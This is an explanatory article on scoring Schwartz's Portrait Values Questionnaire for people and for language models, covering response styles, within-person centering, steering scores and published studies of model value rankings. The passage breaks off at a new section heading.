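# Centering, agreement bias and scale use in scoring language models' value questionnaires

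## How value questionnaires are given to people and to language models

Value questionnaires are surveys that measure what people consider important in life, such as security, pleasure or the welfare of others. The main theory behind them comes from Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Respondents rate a series of short statements on the same scale, and researchers average the ratings into a score for each value. Researchers now also give these questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to describe the values the models express and to check whether an attempt to change those values has worked. A model's scores depend on both the values it expresses and how it uses the answer scale, and researchers disagree about how to separate the two. Some subtract each respondent's average rating before comparing values, some keep that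 average because they consider it informative, and others ask respondents to choose between statements instead of rating them.

### The ten values and their circle

In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from the needs of the body, the demands of dealing with other people and what groups need to survive. He arranges them in a circle in this order: power (status and control over people and resources), achievement (success by social standards), hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (novelty and excitement), self-direction (independent thought and action), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of those close to oneself), tradition (respect for inherited customs and religion), conformity (restraint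 from acts that upset others or break norms) and security (safety and stability), which is next to power.

The order of values around the circle reflects what happens when someone acts on them. Striving for personal success tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement lies across from benevolence. Tradition and conformity both involve submitting to outside expectations, so they lie side by side. Two axes summarize the circle, one running from power and achievement to universalism and benevolence, and the other from self-direction and stimulation to security, conformity and tradition. The order can also be used to predict how the values relate to other variables. Religiosity, for example, is usually associated most strongly with tradition, and the association weakens step by step in both directions until it reaches hedonism. Opposite values conflict when someone pursues them,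 so a person may hold both dear and discover the tension only when a decision forces a choice.

Schwartz (2021) points out in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that researchers can divide the circle into as many segments as they need, because neighboring values blend into each other. His refined theory has nineteen values. For instance, it divides universalism into tolerance, concern for justice and care for nature, and power into dominance over people and control of resources. It also adds humility and face (the wish to keep one's public image and avoid humiliation). In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) analyzed answers from 53,472 people and recovered the nineteen values in the predicted order across the groups.

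### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz's first instrument was a list of abstract terms, which people with little schooling found hard to rate. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) instead uses short descriptions of people. One portrait for power describes a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things. The respondent does not see the word "power" and only judges how much like them this man is: not like me at all (1), not like me (2), a little like me (3), somewhat like me (4), like me (5) or very much like me (6). The newest PVQ replaces "somewhat" with "moderately".

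Only two of the six options express dissimilarity. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that people tend to think it socially desirable to call values important, so most answers fall on the "like me" side, where the extra options allow finer distinctions.

Three versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) are relevant here. The PVQ-21 has two items for each of the ten values, except universalism, which has three. The European Social Survey, which runs every two years across Europe, used this version from 2002 through the survey's eleventh round under the name Human Values Scale. The PVQ-40 has three to six items per value, with three each for stimulation, hedonism and power, and six for universalism. The PVQ-RR has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values. Each of its portraits is a single sentence, while most portraits in the older versions have two.

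The raw score of a value is the mean of the ratings on its items:

raw score = (sum of the ratings on the value's items) / (number of those items)

The three universalism items of the PVQ-21 concern equal treatment for everyone, listening to people who are different, and care for nature. A respondent who answers 6, 5 and 4 has a raw score of 15 / 3 = 5.0. With so few items, moving one answer by one option shifts a two-item score by half a point and a three-item score by a third of a point. Schwartz accepted modest reliability in exchange for breadth. The average alpha, which measures how consistently respondents answer the items for one value (1 is the maximum), is .57 for the PVQ-21, .64 for the PVQ-40 and .77 for the PVQ-RR when researchers score it for the ten values.

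The European Social Survey codes "very much like me" as 1, so GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale, recommends inverting all the codes before scoring so that high numbers mean high importance. This inversion applies to every item and is separate from the use of reversed items, which are statements whose endorsement counts against the value being measured. For example, a reversed item for power might describe a man who doesn't care about money.

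The PVQ has no reverse-scored items. In both the 21-item and the 40-item list that Schwartz proposed, every person described cares about the value in question, and every item in the PVQ-RR describes what is important to someone. The European Social Survey's new twenty-item scale, in use since its 2025–26 round, follows the same pattern. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) prints the full list, and all twenty items open with the same phrase about what matters to "this person". A few contain a negation, such as never violating rules or never suffering humiliation, but endorsing them still raises the score for conformity or face.

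Reversed items would help because they expose agreement that ignores content. *Acquiescent and Socially Desirable Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Value Surveys* (He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues, 2014) used them this way on six scales from large international surveys, averaging the share of positively worded items a respondent agreed with and the share of negatively worded ones. A person who agrees with 80 percent of the positive items and 20 percent of the negative ones averages 50 percent, as one would expect from someone who reads the items. Another who agrees with 80 percent of both averages 80 percent, which reveals a habit of agreeing. On the PVQ, which has no reversed items, these two people could give identical answers. A respondent with a high average rating may find many things important or may call any portrait similar, and the ratings alone cannot show which.

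Items about opposite values can only partly replace the missing reversed items. A respondent who claims to be like both someone who loves risk and someone who avoids all danger may be showing agreement bias. But the theory allows a person to value both excitement and safety, so agreeing with both portraits is not a contradiction, as agreeing with both "money matters to me" and "money means nothing to me" would be.

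### Four habits of answering

A response style is a respondent's preference for certain answer options regardless of what the items are about (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020, *Different Styles, Different Times*). Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas list eight styles in their review. Three of them matter for the PVQ: acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content; extreme responding, the tendency to choose the endpoints of the scale; and midpoint responding, the tendency to stay near its middle. Socially desirable responding, the choice of answers that make a good impression, also matters, but it fits the definition less neatly because it depends on how admirable an item sounds.

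The made-up answers below show how each habit affects a respondent who would otherwise rate benevolence and self-direction high, conformity in the middle and power low. Each value has two items.

| Habit | Benevolence | Self-direction | Conformity | Power | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5 | 5, 4 | 3, 4 | 2, 2 | 3.75 |
| Acquiescence | 6, 6 | 6, 5 | 4, 5 | 3, 3 | 4.75 |
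| Extreme responding | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 1, 6 | 1, 1 | 4.13 |
| Midpoint responding | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 3 | 3.63 |
| Socially desirable responding | 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 1, 1 | 4.00 |

In this example, acquiescence raises every raw score by one point, so the difference between benevolence and power stays at three points. This works only because no answer started at 6, the top of the scale. Extreme responding widens the difference to five points, and midpoint responding narrows it to one. Socially desirable responding also widens it to five, so a respondent who wants to look kind and one who favors the ends of the scale can end up with the same scores for benevolence and power.

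The PVQ's six-point scale is unbalanced. It has no exact middle, and the two central options, 3 and 4, both express some likeness. Someone who keeps to the center therefore agrees mildly with every portrait, and a researcher who only counts "like me" answers will mistake this for agreement bias.

These habits distort people's value scores to different degrees. Schwartz cites research from Finland and Israel that found no relationship between people's tendency to present themselves favorably and how important they said values were. His team nevertheless put the word "very" into four of the 21 portraits because, without it, almost everyone claimed to resemble the person described. Across countries, He and colleagues found a correlation of .48 between acquiescence and socially desirable responding. These findings don't establish how a language model answers, because its habits come from its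 training and may differ from those of any human population.

### Putting the questions to a model

A language model continues the text it receives, so the researcher must turn the questionnaire into a prompt. A typical prompt contains an instruction, one or more portraits, the six answer options and a request to reply with a number only. A script then reads the number from the reply. If the researcher can see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible replies, they can instead weight each of the six numbers by its probability and take the average. This gives an expected rating, such as 4.3, which is finer than a single whole-number choice.

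Giving a questionnaire to a model involves several decisions that hardly arise with people and can change the result. One is whether to put all the items into one conversation or start a new conversation for each. In a single conversation, the model produces each answer from text that includes its earlier answers. This resembles a person filling in a form, but it also means that a string of 5s can make another 5 more likely, whatever the next portrait describes. Separate conversations remove that influence but also prevent the model from weighing one value against another.

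The order of the answer options can affect a model's scores. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, it will score high on every value when the list starts with "very much like me" and low when the list starts at the other end. Researchers can present both orders and average the answers, or compare the two sets to see how large the effect is. Labels can matter too, because a model may respond differently to the numbers 1 to 6 than to the letters A to F.

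Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Averaging over many runs reduces this random variation but doesn't correct a constant bias, such as rating everything one point too high. A hundred runs of one model are closer to one person answering repeatedly than to a hundred respondents. People's answers are only moderately to highly stable when they repeat a questionnaire. When Israeli students completed a PVQ twice, two weeks apart, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from .66 for self-direction to .88 for security.

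Asking how much a person is "like you" assumes that the respondent knows who "you" refers to, which can be unclear even to people. In a pretest of the new European scale, Ukrainian refugees asked the interviewers whether to answer as they had been before the war or as they were now, and Sommer and colleagues report that the word "now" was added to the introduction as a result. With a model, the researcher has to settle this in the prompt. The researcher can leave the model in its default role as an assistant or have it answer as a persona, such as a retired teacher from a small town. A third option is a value instruction, which names the desired outcome directly, such as "answer as someone for whom tradition is very important". The older PVQ versions come in male and female forms that match the respondent's gender, so a researcher who uses one with a model must also choose a pronoun.

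### The steering score

A value instruction is the simplest form of steering, a term that covers any method of changing the values a model expresses. A researcher can also steer by training the model further on selected text, or by adding a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's internal activations while it produces an answer. The value that the method is meant to raise is the target value. To see whether the method works, the researcher usually gives the questionnaire before and after and subtracts:

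steering score = target value's raw score after steering − its raw score before steering

Suppose a model rates both tradition items of the PVQ-21 at 3, and then at 5 once instructed to value tradition. The steering score is 2.0, a large change on a scale with a range of five points. Now suppose the average of the other nineteen items also rises, from 3.8 to 5.0. Some of that rise could reflect a real change in values, since conformity and security are close to tradition on the circle of values and would be expected to rise with it. But the circle gives no reason to expect stimulation and hedonism to rise by the same amount, and if they do, the instruction may mainly have made the model more likely to rate any portrait as similar to itself. The starting rating also limits the steering score, because a model that already rates the target value at 5.5 can gain at most half a point, however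 effective the method.

The steering score is 2.0 whether the other ratings stay the same, fall or rise with the target. The dispute over scoring is about how much of such a difference reflects the value and how much reflects the model's use of the scale.

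## The case for centering ratings on each respondent's own mean

The argument for subtracting a respondent's average rating starts from Schwartz's claim that almost anything a person does serves some values and works against others. Going to church, in his example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it works against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether someone goes depends on how important the first group of values is to them compared with the second. Researchers who want to explain attitudes and behavior should therefore measure how important each value is relative to the person's other values.

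Suppose Anna rates tradition 5 and hedonism 5, while Ben rates tradition 4 and hedonism 2. Anna has the higher raw score for tradition, but the theory predicts that Ben is more likely to attend a Sunday service, because he values tradition more than the pleasures he would miss, while Anna values them equally.

Schwartz's other reason is that people use the answer scale differently. Some rate most values as highly important, some stay in the middle of the scale, and some give high ratings to only a few values. He found these differences in his older survey of abstract terms and again in the PVQ, and he considers it critical to correct for them before comparing individuals or groups.

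These two reasons are independent. If the mean rating is only a habit of answering, researchers should remove it whatever they believe about behavior. They can also remove a mean that reflects sincere conviction if behavior depends only on trade-offs between values, because caring more about everything doesn't change any particular choice. Critics who think the mean is meaningful therefore have to answer both arguments.

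Schwartz also distinguishes ratings, which measure the absolute importance of each value, from rankings, which measure its relative importance. A researcher can derive priorities from ratings but can't recover absolute importance from a ranking. Centering lets the researcher collect the richer data and then extract the relative importance of each value.

Schwartz reports correlations with other variables as evidence that the corrected scores are useful. Among 200 Israelis, religiosity correlated .48 with tradition and −.21 with hedonism. Among 395 Germans, belief in discipline and obedience to authority correlated .54 with conformity and −.40 with self-direction. The correlations with alcohol use among 3,210 South Africans were much weaker, ranging from −.18 for tradition to .12 for hedonism. The signs fit the theory, but judging how much the correction contributed would require comparing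 these correlations with the same ones computed from raw scores.

### The procedure and the rules for using it

For the PVQ-21, the calculation has three steps:

1. Average the ratings on each value's items to get its raw score.
2. Average all 21 ratings to get the respondent's mean rating, which Schwartz's instructions abbreviate as MRAT.
3. Subtract the mean rating from each raw score.

centered score = raw score of the value − mean rating over all items

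If a respondent's 21 ratings add up to 84, the mean rating is 4.0. Ratings of 5 and 6 on the benevolence items give a raw score of 5.5 and a centered score of +1.5. Ratings of 2 and 3 on the power items give a raw score of 2.5 and a centered score of −1.5. A centered score of zero means that a value is about as important to this respondent as their values are on average. A respondent who rates most items 5 can therefore have a centered score of zero on a value that is very important to them.

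Centering is not meant for every analysis. GESIS gives the following rules for the PVQ-21:

| Analysis | Scores to use |
|---|---|
| Comparing the value priorities of individuals or groups | Centered |
| Correlating values with another variable | Centered |
| Studying how the values relate to each other (factor analysis, multidimensional scaling, reliability) | Raw |
| Using several values together as predictors in a regression | Raw |

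The manual for the 57-item version, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), also separates analyses that should use centering from those that should not. GESIS explains that the analyses in the last two rows correct for scale use themselves. Multidimensional scaling, for example, draws a map in which values with higher correlations lie closer together. If a habit of agreeing raises all the correlations by a similar amount, the closest pairs stay closest and the map changes little. A regression with all ten values estimates the effect of each one while holding the other nine constant, so a general tendency to give high ratings is unlikely to be mistaken for the effect of a single value. Centered scores would also cause a technical problem in such a regression, because any nine of them determine the tenth.

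Schwartz describes centering as an alternative to adding each respondent's mean rating to the statistical model as a separate variable, or covariate, which he says researchers have done more often. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* (Sandy, Gosling and colleagues, 2016) offers the same two options for its 20-item and 10-item scales. The methods differ in how much of the mean they remove. Centering subtracts all of it, as if a respondent whose mean is one point higher would also rate every value one point higher. The covariate method estimates the relationship from the sample, so if power ratings rise by only half a point for each point of the mean, it removes half a point for each point.

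The covariate method needs many respondents because it estimates a relationship across them. Centering works on a single completed questionnaire, so it is easier to use when a researcher tests a language model once before and once after a change.

### What centering removes and what it leaves

The table below compares centering with two other corrections for six respondents who each rate four values. Standardizing within persons means centering each respondent's ratings and then dividing them by that respondent's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread around their mean. In the last column, the highest rating has rank 1 and equal ratings share a rank.

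| Ratings | Mean | Centered | Standardized | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5 | +1, 0, 0, −1 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 |
| 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3 | +1, 0, 0, −1 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 |
| 6, 4, 4, 2 | 4 | +2, 0, 0, −2 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 |
| 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.75 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | 2, 2, 2, 4 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
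| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |

The respondents who answered 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4, 3, 3, 2 have the same centered scores, because they differ only in their overall level. The one who answered 6, 4, 4, 2 put the values in the same order but rated them twice as far apart, and the centered scores preserve that difference. Standardized scores and ranks are the same for all three respondents.

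A simple model of scale use explains the pattern. Let t be the importance that a respondent really attaches to a value, and suppose that the respondent turns it into a rating like this:

rating = a + b × t

The constant a shifts every rating up or down by the same amount, as acquiescence does. The factor b stretches the ratings apart if it is above 1, as in extreme responding, or squeezes them together if it is below 1, as in midpoint responding. The respondent's mean rating is then a + b × (mean of t), and subtracting it gives:

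centered score = (a + b × t) − (a + b × mean of t) = b × (t − mean of t)

Centering removes the shift a but leaves the stretch b. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove b as well, since b stretches the standard deviation by the same factor. Converting the ratings to ranks also removes both, because neither a shift nor a stretch changes their order.

Centering removes the mean of t along with a. It can't remove a alone, because the ratings don't show whether strong values (a high mean of t) or a habit of agreeing (a high a) raised a respondent's mean. Whether removing the mean of t is a loss depends on whether Schwartz is right that behavior follows trade-offs between values.

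Schwartz has two reasons for leaving b in the scores. He assumes that differences in spread are real and reflect how sharply people distinguish between their values. He also warns that standardizing multiplies the effect of errors in single answers. The less a respondent distinguishes between values, the more standardizing magnifies small differences. For the respondent who answered 5, 5, 5, 4, the 4 may be a slip. Centering turns it into −0.75, but standardizing turns it into −1.73, which is lower than the −1.41 for the 2 given by the respondent who rated another value 6.

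The assumption that the spread of ratings reflects strength of conviction is harder to defend for a language model. A model that tends to use the ends of the scale will have large positive and negative centered scores, just like a person with strong convictions. If a prompt or further training changes the spread of the model's ratings, its centered scores change too, even if its priorities stay the same.

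The formula also assumes that respondents have room to shift their ratings. Suppose a respondent would otherwise answer 6, 5, 5, 4 but adds a point to every rating. The 6 can't go any higher, so the ratings become 6, 6, 6, 5, and the centered scores change from +1, 0, 0, −1 to +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75. Centering has removed part of the agreement bias, but the value that was rated highest is now tied with two others. This is likely to matter for respondents who rate many portraits near the top of the scale.

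Centering also gives all zeros to anyone who repeats one answer throughout, whether they find all four portraits very similar to themselves (5, 5, 5, 5) or reject all four (2, 2, 2, 2). These respondents may have no priorities, or they may not have read the items. A researcher who wants to exclude people for repeating an answer has to count the repetitions in the raw ratings, before centering. In a sample of people, this exclusion removes a few careless respondents, but in repeated runs of one language model it could remove every run, and with them the evidence that the model answers 5 to everything.

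### Scores that sum to zero

Centering also makes a respondent's value scores depend on each other. If every value has the same number of items, the centered scores sum to zero, so one score can rise only if another falls. Researchers call such scores ipsative.

The constraint has a precise effect on correlations. Suppose there are k values whose centered scores all have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation), and call their average correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the contributions from every pair, which here gives:

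variance of the sum = k × variance + k × (k − 1) × r × variance

Since the sum is zero for every respondent, its variance is zero too. Dividing by k and by the variance leaves 1 + (k − 1) × r = 0, so:

r = −1 / (k − 1)

The average correlation is −0.33 for the four values in the examples above, −0.11 for ten values and −0.06 for nineteen. These negative correlations come from the arithmetic of centering and would appear even if respondents answered at random. This is another reason to study the structure of values with raw scores.

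Raw scores, by contrast, are mostly positively correlated. GESIS publishes correlations between the ten values for nearly 3,000 Germans who took part in the European Social Survey in 2012, estimated from raw ratings with a statistical model that allows for measurement error. The correlations average about +.32, and only nine of the 45 are negative. Even achievement and benevolence, which are opposed values, correlate at +.28. Differences in scale use could produce this pattern, but so could some people caring more about many things at once.

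If the centered scores add up to zero for everyone and vary about equally, their correlations with any other variable, such as age, also add up to roughly zero. The covariate method has nearly the same effect, and Schwartz's results fit this pattern. Among 5,867 Italians, five values correlated positively with age, from .13 for universalism to .26 for tradition, and five negatively, from −.07 for power to −.35 for hedonism. The ten correlations add up to −.11.

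The positive and negative correlations are therefore not separate discoveries. Older Italians give tradition a higher priority relative to hedonism than younger ones do, but the corrected figures can't show whether they care more about tradition, less about pleasure, or both. Centering doesn't determine which values have positive correlations and which have negative ones, however. Tradition, conformity and security all rise with age, while stimulation and hedonism fall. This pattern is a finding about people, and it agrees with the circle.

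### Subtracting the item mean or the value mean

Schwartz and GESIS subtract the mean of all the items. A researcher could instead subtract the mean of the ten raw value scores. The two means are identical when every value has the same number of items. In the PVQ-21, however, universalism has one more item than each of the other values, so it has more influence on the item mean.

Centering on the item mean and centering on the mean of the ten raw value scores give different results when only one value changes. Suppose a respondent raises both tradition ratings by 2 points and leaves the other 19 alone. The item mean rises by 4/21, or 0.19, so the centered score for tradition rises by 2 − 0.19 = 1.81. The mean of the ten raw scores rises by 2/10, or 0.20, so under that rule the centered score rises by 1.80. If the respondent instead raises only the three universalism ratings by 2 points each,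 the item mean rises by 6/21, or 0.29. The centered score for universalism then rises by 1.71 under the item-mean rule and by 1.80 under the value-mean rule.

| Questionnaire and value | Share of items | Centered rise, item mean | Centered rise, value mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-21, any two-item value | 2 of 21 | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| PVQ-21, universalism | 3 of 21 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| PVQ-40, stimulation | 3 of 40 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
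| PVQ-40, universalism | 6 of 40 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| PVQ-RR, any of the nineteen values | 3 of 57 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

Centering on the item mean therefore removes between 5 and 15 percent of even a perfectly targeted change, and it removes the most for the value with the most items. The centered scores of unchanged values also fall slightly. In the tradition example, the other nine scores each drop by 0.19 although the respondent answered their items as before. These losses are small compared with the changes a general rise in ratings can produce, but they matter when a researcher compares how easily different values can be raised.

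When values have unequal numbers of items, subtracting the item mean also means that the centered scores may not add up to exactly zero. If a respondent's raw score for universalism is one point above the average of the ten raw scores, the ten centered scores add up to −0.48. The sum is exactly zero only if each score is weighted by its number of items, which is three for universalism and two for each of the other values. The nineteen values of the PVQ-RR have equal numbers of items, so the problem doesn't arise unless a researcher combines them into the original ten, which gives universalism nine items and achievement three.

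### Centered rankings from six language models

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) applied Schwartz's scoring to language models. They gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2, all since superseded by newer models. They put all 57 items in a single prompt and asked for ratings without explanations. For comparison, they used Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 49 cultural groups.

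They wanted to know whether a model could produce a believable population of different people, so they tried five types of prompt:

- The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions.
- The "value anchor" prompt told the model to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws".
- The demographic prompt gave an age, a gender, an occupation and a hobby.
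- The persona prompt used a short character description that the model had written earlier.
- The names prompt gave only a title and a surname.

Each model answered the questionnaire 300 times with each type of prompt, half with the male version and half with the female. Rozen and colleagues ran the full set at each of two temperatures, 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and 0 allows almost none.

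To rank the values, they averaged the three ratings for each value and subtracted the mean of all the ratings in the same conversation. They compared the resulting order with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Many combinations of model and prompt scored above .8, but GPT-4 with the basic prompt scored very low. For the value anchor and names prompts, they also published the centered means of all nineteen values, which are enough to calculate the correlations. The table gives these correlations for temperature 0, along with a measure of how closely the relations among the values match those in people, where a lower number means a closer match.

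| Model | Rank correlation, value anchor | Rank correlation, names | Difference in structure, value anchor | Difference in structure, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .82 | .90 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini Pro | .79 | .84 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .75 | .72 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .83 | .81 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .81 | .85 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | .80 | .82 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

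Putting a surname in the prompt produces about as good a ranking of values as stating a priority. The models put benevolence and universalism near the top and power at the bottom, as people do on average. But this agreement can be fragile. When Rozen and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, Gemini Pro's correlation with the names prompt fell from .84 to .49, and caring for close others dropped from third place to thirteenth.

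Centering could not have affected these rank correlations. It subtracts the same number from all nineteen values in a conversation, so centered and raw scores rank the values the same way, both within each conversation and after averaging across 300 complete conversations. The good match with people is therefore no evidence for or against centering.

Centering does matter when Rozen and colleagues compare the size of the scores. The human averages range from +0.79 for caring for close others to −1.40 for dominance over people, a spread of about 2.2 points. With the value anchor prompt at temperature 0, the models' averages spread over 2.8 to 4.1 points. The wider spread could mean a larger b in the formula above, which is a habit of using more of the scale, or sharper priorities. It may also come from the averaging, since people with opposite priorities pull a group's averages toward zero.

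A table of centered means doesn't show the respondent's overall mean rating. For example, when GPT-4 answered under different names at temperature 0, six values shared the top score of +0.66. The model could have rated all six values 6, with an overall mean of 5.34, or all six 5, with an overall mean of 4.34. The centered scores would be the same in both cases, but in the first the model would have been close to endorsing everything except power.

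To study how the values relate to one another, Rozen and colleagues correlated each pair across the 300 conversations and used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a map. They then rotated and shifted the map to fit the human one as closely as possible and summed the remaining squared distances. They don't mention centering when they describe this analysis. If they used raw scores, that would agree with GESIS's rule for structural analyses.

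Here the prompts differed much more. At temperature 0, the value anchor prompt came closest to the human map for all six models, and over both temperatures its differences ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, compared with 0.42 to 0.92 for the basic prompt. With the basic prompt, the models either gave nearly the same answers every time or rated items for the same value inconsistently, so there was little meaningful variation to correlate. A model can get a high rank correlation without such variation, because it can match the human average by repeating one typical profile 300 times.

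Rozen and colleagues attributed the value anchor's success to its effect on the other ratings. They aligned the results so that the anchored value always came first, then averaged the scores at each position around the circle. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbors nearly as high, and the values on the far side lowest. The curve resembled a sine wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

The zero-sum constraint can't explain this shape. If an anchor raised only its own value, centering would lower the other eighteen by the same small amount, about a nineteenth of the rise, wherever they were on the circle. The gradual decline from the anchor's neighbors to the opposite side means the models adjusted the other values according to how compatible they were with the anchor. All the ratings could also have risen together, because that would lift the whole curve without changing its shape.

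## The case for keeping the mean rating

Centering removes any general rise in a respondent's ratings, which loses information if the rise reflects something real about the respondent. Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that it may. In Schwartz's older survey, people rate each value as a guiding principle in their life. Someone who rates every value low may not be guided much by any of them, while someone who rates many values high may have firm ideas about how to live. Borg and Bardi call this difference value-guidedness and expect it to go together with well-being and a sense of meaning.

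Some people rate even opposed values highly. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019) explain in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's …?* that this doesn't contradict the circle, which only implies that opposed values conflict relative to a person's own mean. They describe a German typology by Klages that includes "active realists", who rate both traditional duties and self-realization highly, and "the disadvantaged and disillusioned", who rate both low. Klages thought active realists were especially good at handling varied challenges, but Roßteutscher objected that competent citizens should be able to set clear priorities among conflicting values. Centered scores can't help settle this disagreement, because both types score near zero on every value.

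### How much the mean rating contains

Borg and Bardi computed the first principal component of the ten value scores in six samples. This component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between respondents. The table shows the share of variation it captures and its correlation with respondents' mean ratings.

| Sample | Questionnaire | Average correlation between values | Share of first component | Correlation with mean rating |
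|---|---|---|---|---|
| 327 British psychology students | Schwartz's older survey | .39 | 46% | .995 |
| 69 British students | PVQ-40 | .24 | 33% | .978 |
| 2,261 British residents | PVQ-21 | .24 | 32% | .994 |
| 151 American adults | PVQ-40 | .20 | 29% | .978 |
| 75 Iranian students | PVQ-40 | .16 | 27% | .992 |
| 54,673 residents of 29 European countries | PVQ-21 | .27 | 34% | .994 |

The British residents are part of the European sample, so those two rows are not independent. In every sample the mean rating is nearly the same as the first component, so centering removes the largest source of differences between respondents.

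The size of the component follows roughly from the average correlation r between the k values:

share of the first component ≈ (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For the Europeans, this gives (1 + 9 × .27) / 10 = .34, as in the table. When most of the correlations are positive and similar in size, the ten weights are also similar, and a sum with equal weights is the mean multiplied by a constant. This would happen whether the correlations came from conviction or from a habit of agreeing. The close match between the weighted sum and the mean therefore shows how much centering discards, but not whether the discarded part means anything.

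### The circle in raw and centered data

Borg and Bardi also used multidimensional scaling to map the ten values with raw and with centered scores. They measured fit by stress, which is 0 when the distances on the map match the correlations perfectly. They made one set of maps in which the values could lie anywhere and another in which they had to lie on a perfect circle.

| Sample | Free map, raw | Free map, centered | Circle, raw | Circle, centered |
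|---|---|---|---|---|
| British psychology students | .078 | .128 | .195 | .155 |
| British students | .074 | .086 | .165 | .106 |
| British residents | .053 | .059 | .082 | .070 |
| American adults | .039 | .046 | .076 | .059 |
| Iranian students | .096 | .139 | .229 | .153 |
| Europeans | .038 | .039 | .101 | .045 |

In all six samples, centered scores fit the perfect circle better than raw scores did, but raw scores fit the free maps better. Borg and Bardi had expected centering to lower the stress in general and considered their predictions confirmed, but it did so only for the circular maps.

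Even there, the better fit doesn't prove that centering removed only noise, because centering itself favors a circular arrangement. When the centered scores have equal variances, every value has the same average correlation with the other nine, because the scores must sum to zero. No value is then more closely related to the rest than any other, so none is drawn toward the middle of the map.

Such maps show values but not people. Borg and Bardi also used unfolding, which places both in one space, with each person closest to the values that person rates highest. They turned each rating into a distance by subtracting it from the top of the scale, so on the PVQ a 6 becomes 0 and a 2 becomes 4.

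For the 69 British students, a two-dimensional unfolding of the raw ratings had a stress of .170 and showed no circle. Adding a third dimension reduced the stress to .137, and the circle appeared in an almost flat plane that accounted for 97.4 percent of the variation in the values' positions. The students' distances from this plane correlated −.84 with their mean ratings. In the other samples that Borg and Bardi unfolded, the correlation ranged from −.76 to −.87.

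One can picture the values as points around the edge of a disk. A person who rates everything highly is near the disk, while a person who rates everything low is well above or below it, far from all the values. Centering moves both people into the disk, which is why earlier analyses of centered ratings needed only two dimensions. Researchers can therefore find Schwartz's circle without centering if they allow for the extra dimension. But a habit of choosing low numbers would put someone as far from the disk as real indifference would.

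### What the mean rating predicts

Borg and Bardi tested whether the mean rating is meaningful by correlating it with answers to other questions in the European sample, five on well-being and three on religion and social life. The table also gives the correlations for two of the ten values, using both raw and centered scores.

| Question | Mean rating | Self-direction, raw | Self-direction, centered | Tradition, raw | Tradition, centered |
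|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of direction in life | .22 | .23 | .11 | .06 | −.07 |
| Optimism about own future | .21 | .22 | .10 | .02 | −.11 |
| Positive feelings about oneself | .24 | .23 | .09 | .04 | −.12 |
| Energy in the past week | .17 | .18 | .09 | −.01 | −.13 |
| General health | .14 | .18 | .11 | −.10 | −.22 |
| Meeting friends, relatives or colleagues | .09 | .11 | .07 | −.07 | −.14 |
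| Religiosity | .11 | −.03 | −.13 | .33 | .30 |
| Attending religious services | .07 | −.06 | −.13 | .27 | .26 |

The mean rating predicts the well-being answers about as well as self-direction does, and better than it predicts religion or social life. Borg and Bardi expected this pattern if the mean reflects value-guidedness. Centering halves the correlation between self-direction and a sense that life has a direction. This makes sense to them because that feeling should depend on holding some value strongly, not just more strongly than other values.

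The raw scores for all ten values correlate positively with a sense of direction in life, at .13 on average. The ten correlations for the centered scores add up to .01, as the zero-sum constraint requires. A researcher with only the centered scores would miss that people who rate values highly in general also tend to report a stronger sense of direction.

The relationship is weak, though. A correlation of .22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the differences between people. Response habits could also explain it. Respondents answered the questions on optimism and on feeling positive about themselves by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, so a habit of agreeing could raise both these answers and the value ratings. The questions on direction, energy and health used other scales, but people who like to present themselves favorably could still choose the better-sounding answers. Descriptions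 by respondents' friends, or other evidence from outside the questionnaire, would test value-guidedness more directly.

### How centering changes a correlation

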